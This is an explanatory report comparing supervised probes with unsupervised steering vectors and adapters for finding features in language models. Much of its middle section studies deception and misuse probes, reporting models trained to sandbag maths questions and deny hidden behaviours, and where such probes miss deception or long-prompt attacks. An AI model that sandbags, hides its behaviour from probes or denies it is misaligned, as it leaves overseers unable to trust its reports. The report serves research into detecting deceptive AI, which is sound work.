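# Finding model features without labels: unsupervised steering vectors and adapters compared with supervised probes

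## Activations, directions, probes and steering vectors

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in the numbers correspond to which properties of the text. One established tool is the supervised probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a chosen concept from the model's internal numbers. In unsupervised steering, a newer approach, an algorithm searches without a chosen concept for small internal changes that have large effects later in the computation. The researcher then looks at what the changed model writes.

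### Layers and the residual stream

The models in this report are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

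*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each part of a transformer as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its own result back in. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. An activation here means the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

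Elhage and colleagues also point out that a model would behave exactly the same if its whole residual stream were rotated along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. So there is no particular reason to expect the 437th number in an activation to mean anything by itself. Any meaning is more likely to lie in a direction that runs across many of the numbers.

Although each layer adds its output to the residual stream, adding a vector v at an early layer does not simply add v to the activation twenty layers later. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the MLPs and normalisation steps in between respond non-linearly, and that attention starts to draw differently on the other tokens. The effect of an added vector therefore can't be predicted from the architecture alone, and the only way to find out is to run the model.

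### Features as directions, and an exception

A feature is a property that the model represents and can use in later computation. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. The further an activation extends along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as furry. The dot product of the activation with a unit vector in that direction measures how far it extends. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this hypothesis the basis for steering vectors, and linear probes also rely on it.

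A layer can store more features than it has dimensions because feature directions need not be exactly perpendicular and any one input involves only a few features. Under reasonable assumptions about that sparsity, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that a single layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that later layers can still access. Researchers therefore cannot list a model's features by going through its dimensions one at a time.

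Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025, and found that the papers mean different things by it. The hypothesis has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues would prefer each claim to specify its model, layer, feature and data set, so that it can be shown to be wrong.

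Days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the strong version. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. If Monday is day 0, then day α sits near the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), so locating a day takes two numbers. Two separate one-dimensional features also take two numbers, so Engels and colleagues set a stricter test. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its space can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. The circle of days is irreducible, at least to a good approximation, while a feature that combines latitude and longitude might not be.

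The circle lies in a plane inside activation space, so it is still linear in that looser sense. But no single steering vector can shift every day to the next, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the vector from Thursday to Friday.

### Probe, steering vector, adapter

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image models. For an activation h it computes

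softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are the probe's own trainable weights and the softmax turns the results into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept W shrinks to a single vector w, and the probe in effect measures how far h extends along w. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: they take a reading and leave the network as it was. A small example comes from *LPASS* (2025), which concerns vulnerability detection in software. There a probe might take the activations for a piece of code and predict how many lines it has.

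A steering vector is a fixed vector v that the researcher adds to the activation h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + v. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built such vectors from two prompts by subtracting the activations for one from the activations for the other and scaling the result. When they used "weddings" and a blank space as the prompts and added the vector at the best layer, GPT-2-XL brought up weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without the vector.

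More often, researchers average over many contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs built to differ in one concept. A typical pair repeats the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that displays some behaviour and once with the other letter. Im and Li (2025) show in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that one set of pairs can yield several different vectors: the mean of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, or the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sides apart. That classifier is a probe, so a probe's weights can also be used as a steering vector.

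The low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix instead of an activation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap way to fine-tune large models. They freeze the original matrix W and train only a correction:

W' = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r can be very small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough in GPT-3, whose activations have 12,288 entries. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A for a rank-one correction hold 24,576 in total.

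At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so for an input x the adapter adds (a·x)b to the matrix's output. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) calls a the read vector and b the write vector. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). The adapter adds (0, 6) for the input (3, 1) and nothing for the input (0, 1), whereas a steering vector of (0, 2) would add (0, 2) in both cases. Higher-rank adapters use several such pairs at once. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets A as a set of conditions and B as the set of steering directions that those conditions switch on.

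In practice, the conditional part can matter surprisingly little. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with adapters on several tasks, such as always choosing the safer of two options. They then examined the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 40 tokens, half of them from a passage unrelated to the training, about the Battle of Trafalgar. These vectors lay almost on one line, so the adapter acted more or less like a steering vector of varying strength.

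### Reading is one thing, changing another

Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation and the use of a representation. A representation has formed if someone can read the information from an activation, and the model uses it if changing the activation changes what the model does. An accurate probe is evidence only of formation. To test use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by erasing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this as a remedy for the fact that probing only shows correlation.

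GPT-2 has the weekday circle, but when Engels and colleagues asked it 49 questions like "two days from Monday", it got 8 right, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B got 31 and 29 right. In those two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one day's point on the circle to another's and set everything outside the circle to its average. The answers changed to match the new day, and in early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. So these two models use the circle to represent the day named in the question.

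A model can represent the months in a circle without calculating by moving around it, so someone who sees only the circle can guess the wrong algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten, gets 14, and converts 14 to February a few layers later. When they copied the internal sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The sum forms at layer 18, but the circle does not reliably appear at the position where the model gives its answer until layers 22 to 25.

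Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" sits slightly towards Sunday on the circle of days, as if the points between days represented hours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Their causal test suggested that this shift has almost no effect on the hour the model predicts. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same length in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

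Steering can mislead because a vector that changes behaviour need not be one the model uses when it isn't steered. Adding the vector may produce activations that ordinary text never produces. For example, Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the surrounding text gives to all seven weekdays alike, and found that weekdays in natural text form seven clusters with largely empty arcs between them. Very different vectors may also have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors for one task from several random starting points, the resulting vectors had little similarity in direction.

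### What a person supplies

"Supervised" and "unsupervised" sound like two boxes, but the methods differ by degrees in how much a person decides beforehand.

| Method | What a person supplies | Does the person choose the concept first? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | A label for every training example | Yes |
| Difference-in-means vector | Many contrast pairs, with the sides marked | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues' steering vector | One pair of prompts | Yes |
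| Contrast-consistent search; principal components of contrast data | Contrast data without labels | Yes, by building the contrast |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of unlabelled text | No |
| Unsupervised steering | As little as one prompt | No |

The methods in the middle rows are hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation, and principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Neither needs labels for which statements are true, but someone has to write the statements in contrasting form, which means deciding in advance to look for truth. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. It doesn't require that decision, but it needs a great deal of text.

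Unsupervised steering needs the least supervision. The 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced steering vectors and adapters trained only to change a later layer's activations as much as possible, often on a single prompt. A person still picks the prompt, the layer to modify, the later layer to measure and the size of the modification. Too small a modification does nothing, and too large a one produces gibberish. In the post, the author judged which sizes in between gave fluent text that differed from the model's usual output.

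The choices a researcher makes beforehand limit what a method can find. Lee and colleagues describe a case involving a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence that the model did not represent the board linearly. Relabelling the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms that the original labels did not use.

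A search without labels can, with luck, find a feature that nobody had in mind. One adapter in the 2024 post, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made the small model Qwen-1.8B-Base reason through its sums in Portuguese. Probably nobody would have assembled labelled examples of that in advance. But the search provides no accuracy score and no name for what it finds, and it may miss the concept an auditor cares about, which a probe would at least have tested for. Instead of labelling examples beforehand, someone has to read the changed model's output afterwards and decide what the vector or adapter does.

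## How supervised probes find a concept, and what their accuracy shows

Deception is a useful example of how researchers build a supervised probe, because several groups have built probes for it using nearly the same method. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of that method that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025.

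### Fitting a probe

Natarajan and colleagues train a probe to detect the intention to deceive. They give Gemma 2 9B about 200 short factual statements, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The model sees each statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The instruction serves as the label, so nobody has to label examples by hand. They discard the last five tokens of each statement because those tokens reveal whether it is true, and the probe is meant to detect intention rather than truth.

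They then save the residual-stream activation at layer 20 for each remaining token. Each activation h becomes a training example with a label y, which is 1 under the deceptive instruction and 0 under the honest one. Logistic regression computes a score s = w·h + b and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss on one example is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If s = 2, then p is about 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the label is 1 and 2.13 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training adjusts w and b to make the average loss as small as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, because an activation has thousands of entries and a probe trained on only a few hundred statements can otherwise fit their labels using chance patterns.

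Natarajan and colleagues score a whole response by averaging over its tokens. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. When they trained probes on 80% of a deception data set and tested them on the other 20%, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten data sets.

Larger projects put much more effort into the labels. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, describes a probe trained on about a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations. A language model divided the conversations into passages and judged each one by working through a fixed set of policy questions. It left a passage unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. The probe therefore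 learns the language model's interpretation of the policy, including its mistakes. The researchers also kept related conversations together in either the training or the test data, since near-copies of training examples in the test set would inflate the score.

### The difference in means

A simpler method needs no training at all. Average the activations of the deceptive examples, average those of the honest ones, and subtract:

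w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The previous section described steering with this vector. We can also use it to detect the concept in a new activation h, by computing w·h and comparing the result with a threshold.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why this vector and the logistic one can point in different directions. Suppose that truth has the direction t = (1, 0) and an unrelated feature has the direction f = (1, 1). A true statement has the activation t + cf and a false one has −t + cf, where c varies between statements independently of truth. On average c cancels out, so the difference in means is 2t = (2, 0). But a reading along t gives 1 + c for true statements and −1 + c for false ones, so a large positive or negative c can give the score the wrong sign. The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to f, so c drops out and the score is exactly 1 or −1. Logistic regression is fitted only to separate the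 two classes, so it moves towards (1, −1).

For steering, (2, 0) is the better choice. Adding it to a false statement's activation produces a true statement's activation and leaves c unchanged. Adding (1, −1) adds 2t − f, which makes the same change to truth but also lowers the unrelated feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) treats these as two meanings of a linear feature: the direction that separates two classes and the direction that moves an activation from one class to the other. The experiments in *The Geometry of Truth* are consistent with this distinction. Difference-in-means probes classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression did, but their directions had more influence on the model's outputs. For detection alone, logistic regression can work better. It did best among the deception probes that Apollo Research compared, according to *Probing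 and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix corrects for how activations vary within each class, giving Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that logistic regression finds this same direction when the classes are balanced and follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. If the variance is also equal in every direction, the correction leaves the direction unchanged, so all three methods give the same direction. Real activations meet these conditions only roughly. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) proves a weaker result that holds much more generally. If two classes overlap and their means differ, the logistic weights make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference in means.

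In practice the two directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between them for compassion in a Llama model, where 1 means identical directions. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80. The difference in means also tends to be more repeatable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split a set of topics in half and compared the directions from the two halves. In one model, on English text, the agreement was 0.858 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.516 for logistic weights. On Yoruba text neither method gave a repeatable direction, with agreements of 0.105 and −0.016. A probe may therefore classify well even though its weights depend heavily on its training examples,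 so it is risky to treat those weights as the model's own direction for the concept.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe has trainable weights of its own, and a large one can learn almost any labelling as long as the activations identify the input. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

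Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra capacity mostly helped it memorise the random tags.

They addressed this by cutting the probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10, which kept accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Which layer looked better also depended on whether probes were compared by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against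 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

That comparison also points to a weakness in the measure. Accuracy on the control task depends partly on how easily the word can be identified from the activations, so it reflects the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe looked the least selective by this measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

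*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. She first sends a small block of tags uncompressed. Both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the tags are sent. Sending a compressed tag takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to that tag. If a simple rule links the activations to the tags, the probe finds it early and the whole message is short.

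On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the layer below, which holds ELMo's initial word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still took fewer kilobits to send, 173 against 302. Unlike accuracy, message length also hardly changed across ten probe designs, so researchers do not have to search for a probe of the right size.

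A probe for a concept like deception is less likely to memorise words, because the same word can appear in both honest and dishonest responses. The more serious problem is that the labels may coincide with something other than deception.

### Labels that coincide with something else

*Rift* (2026) trained a probe to tell lies from honest answers on facts from one subject, such as geography, then tested it on others, such as science or history. But every prompt for a lie began by proposing a game of fiction, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game. Testing it on another subject doesn't rule this out, because the prompts for lies open the same way in every subject.

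Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard deception probe often flagged harmless fiction. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the company's aircraft, but the probe marks the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions to tell outright lies classified this example correctly.

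Once researchers suspect a correlate, they can build a control for it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence against position as the explanation, though it can't rule out correlates that the researchers didn't control for.

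### Information the model does not use

Even if a probe reads exactly the intended concept, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs from a standard data set in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained a second set of networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both sets of networks for tense using new sentences.

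Probes on one type of network reached 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but was again nearly the same in both conditions. Memorising words could not explain the results, because the words that carried the tense in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data.

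They also built an artificial version in which the network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. Half of the strings had a c inserted at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a large language model can retain a lot of it.

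In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words, to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations to zero along the probe's directions, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

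| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
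| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The model predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any information was removed. Removing information about the broad part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered word-prediction accuracy.

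The row for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves hardly anything, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Removing a property may also remove correlated properties. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. For parts of speech, accuracy returned to roughly its original level or higher, so the loss of the labels was enough to explain the damage.

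The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether the input includes the word BERT is predicting, as it did in those experiments. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. So BERT appeared to make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word was hidden.

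The procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so later layers could still use the property in a non-linear form. It also has to remove more than a single probe's direction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used the same repeated removal and found about 20 separate linear directions that predicted deception in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. If erasing just one of them didn't change the model's behaviour, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

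### Deception and misuse probes on unfamiliar data

A probe can be a useful detector even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds, as long as the probe is accurate. But it will also have to be accurate in situations unlike its training data, where recent probes have done much worse.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard deception probe, trained only on the short factual statements, on ten richer data sets. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, while probes trained directly on each data set scored nearly perfectly. The standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a set where models were pressured to contradict facts they could otherwise state correctly. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

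They then trained 2,000 probes to see which choices mattered. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. Picking the best wording for each data set raised the mean AUROC to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they picked each wording after seeing its results on that data set.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares models told to lie with models trained to lie. The 13 trained models had hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English, and denied them when asked. Apollo's type of probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.52 on the trained models, which is close to guessing. The accuracy of a new probe, which reads the model's activation as it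 answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so lies did tend to score higher, but the threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary conversations was in the wrong place. They also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for a published Apollo Research result. Apollo had originally reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Correcting the code lowered the first figure to 73.2%.

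Misuse probes have performed better, perhaps because their training data is much broader. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so it is much more complex than a single linear direction. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out data. On an outside set of single requests, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

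### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe might mean that the model does not represent the concept, but there are usually several other explanations, such as the way the probe combines its scores across tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and averaged its score over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts full of computer code. Gemini's activations still contained the information. When the researchers used the highest value of a moving average instead, the same kind of linear probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. However, it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, up from 8% with averaging over all tokens.

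A probe's training examples may also be poorly suited to the test. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained logistic probes for deception on one collection of lies and tested them on four others in Mistral Small 3.1. The average AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained within each test set averaged 0.93, although these also used different tokens, taken from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. In one test set, where the model falsely denied knowing something, the transferred probe scored between 0.13 and 0.14. Reversing its output would give an AUROC of about 0.86, so the probe's direction carried a good deal of information about these labels, but with the wrong sign.

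Sometimes the labels are the problem, as with the black and white Othello stones in the previous section. Labels for lies can also be wrong because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief either way. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so a probe that finds no lie in such a model may be correct.

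A linear probe can't find some concepts even with perfect labels and unlimited data. Suppose a model represents two features as separate numbers, each 0 or 1, and the concept applies when exactly one of them is present. The positive examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the negative examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If all four are equally common, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5). The difference in means is zero, and *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* shows that the logistic weights must then be zero as well. So if a linear probe learns nothing from plenty of data, the labelled concept doesn't shift the average activation at that layer for that kind of text.

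A probe with a hidden layer could easily solve this example, but it might combine the two features itself even if the model never does. To find out whether the model combines them, a researcher would again have to change the activations and see how the model's behavior changes.

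## Searching for steering vectors that change later layers most

A researcher can also change the activations first and work out afterwards what the change means. In April 2024, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner published a method for this in the post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Later papers call the method MELBO. It adjusts a steering vector at an early layer to move the activations at a much later layer as far as possible from their normal values.

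### What the search maximises

The algorithm first runs the model on a prompt without changing anything, and saves the target-layer activation at each token. It then adds a vector v to the residual stream at the source layer, the same vector at every token, and runs the model again. Write zᵢₜ(0) for the saved activation at token t of prompt i, and zᵢₜ(v) for the activation with the vector added. The search looks for the v that gives the largest value of

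Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(v) − zᵢₜ(0)‖^p )^(1/q), with ‖v‖ = R.

The double bars mean the ordinary length of a vector, so ‖zᵢₜ(v) − zᵢₜ(0)‖ is the distance one activation has moved. The inner sum runs over tokens and the outer sum over prompts. Often there is only one prompt, so the outer sum has a single term.

The radius R fixes the length of v. Without it, the algorithm could increase the distance simply by making v longer, and the result would reveal little about which direction matters. Mack and Turner suggest values of R between 0.1 and 10.

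The exponent p determines whether a vector scores higher for moving many tokens a little or a few tokens a lot. Suppose one vector moves four tokens by 3 each, while another moves one token by 5 and doesn't move the other three. With p = 2 the sums are 36 and 25, so the first vector scores higher. With p = 4 they are 324 and 625, so the second does. Mack and Turner recommend 2 or 4. Larger values tended to give vectors that did nothing or produced gibberish.

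The choice of q affects how easily the search starts, because a random vector barely moves the target layer and the first distances are small. If one token has moved by 0.1 and p = 4, then q = 1 gives a score of 0.0001 and a nearly flat slope of 0.004, while q = 4 makes the score equal to the distance itself, with a slope of 1. With a single prompt, q does not change which vector is best, because taking a root preserves the order of the scores. With several prompts, q also affects their relative weight, and q = 1 gives more weight to prompts on which the vector already has a large effect.

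By default, the method changes layer 8 (the source) and measures the effect eight layers before the end (the target), which is layer 16 in the 24-layer Qwen-1.8B. Mack and Turner base this choice on a rough hypothesis that a transformer's early layers compute simple properties of the text, its middle layers turn these into a plan for the response, and its last layers turn the plan into words. If so, changing an early layer and measuring before the last layers should mostly detect differences in the plan. They usually include the distances at all tokens in the prompt, but sometimes only those at the last few, where a chat model is about to begin its answer.

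The search uses gradient ascent. The algorithm starts from a random vector v of length R, calculates which small change to v would increase the score fastest, moves v that way, restores its length to R and repeats. The model's weights stay frozen. The score has many peaks, so the algorithm finds a nearby one, which may not be the highest. Mack and Turner therefore repeat the search from other random vectors, in the hope that different peaks correspond to different behaviours. They can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which they found particularly useful in larger models. The same objective can train adapters. Later algorithms find hundreds of directions at once.

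### Why a large effect might point to a feature

Mack and Turner argue that their search, unlike a probe, finds directions that the model uses. They reason that if a vector has an unusually large effect on later activations for its length, later layers must be using its direction. They call this the principle that high-impact features are structurally important.

The argument depends on trained networks damping out most small changes. A random vector has little overlap with any particular feature. In Qwen-1.8B, where activations have 2,048 entries, a random vector of length 7 typically moves the activation only about 7/√2048, or 0.15, along a given feature direction, while a vector of the same length aligned with the feature moves it the full 7. If later layers respond strongly to features and ignore most other changes, a search for large effects should find vectors with large components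 along features.

One prompt could then be enough to find a feature. The search might also find features that ordinary text rarely or never activates. A sparse autoencoder is unlikely to learn these, because it is trained only to reconstruct the activations in its training data. Mack and Turner allow for an exception, since a model might represent whether its input is unusual even when the input is ordinary text, and an autoencoder could learn that feature.

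Mack and Turner's main evidence is a comparison with random vectors. At the radius R where learned vectors gave interesting results, random vectors usually left the answer unchanged or only reworded it. Learned vectors often had a middle range of R in which the text stayed fluent but its content changed, while random vectors seemed to have no such range. They describe this as a subjective impression, but they published notebooks with a random baseline so others could check it.

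A learned vector predictably moves the target layer further than a random one, because the algorithm selected it for that. The fluent text is more informative, because the objective doesn't reward fluency and a vector could also move the activations a long way by breaking the model. The search often found vectors that coherently changed the subject or method instead, which suggests that they act on something organised in the model.

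*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) provides independent evidence for the damping. Its experiments gradually moved the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's and measured how much the model's output changed. The output hardly changed across long stable regions, then changed a great deal at the boundaries between them. Models with random weights had no stable regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Dissimilar prompts tended to lie in different regions.

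This may explain why R has a useful middle range. A vector has to be long enough to move the activation across a boundary, and a well-chosen direction reaches one sooner than a random one. But the experiments moved between activations produced by real prompts, so they don't show whether a boundary found by the search separates two states the model would enter without steering.

### Step-by-step arithmetic

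Mack and Turner tested whether the search could have discovered chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They gave Qwen-1.8B-Base, a model trained only to continue text, a short arithmetic problem in which a and b were defined as small sums and the model had to compute a times b. The prompt began with a solved example that stated the answer without any working, so the model did the same with the new problem. It got 11% of such problems right.

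Of 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, 7 made the model write out its reasoning. One of the seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%. On the training prompt, the steered model gave a wrong answer before working through the problem correctly, and on other problems it sometimes wrote the whole calculation on one line.

The search never had access to a correct answer, so the model must already have been able to do these sums, and the vector changed whether it used that ability. The improvement on new numbers also suggests that the vector captured a way of answering, not just an odd continuation of one prompt.

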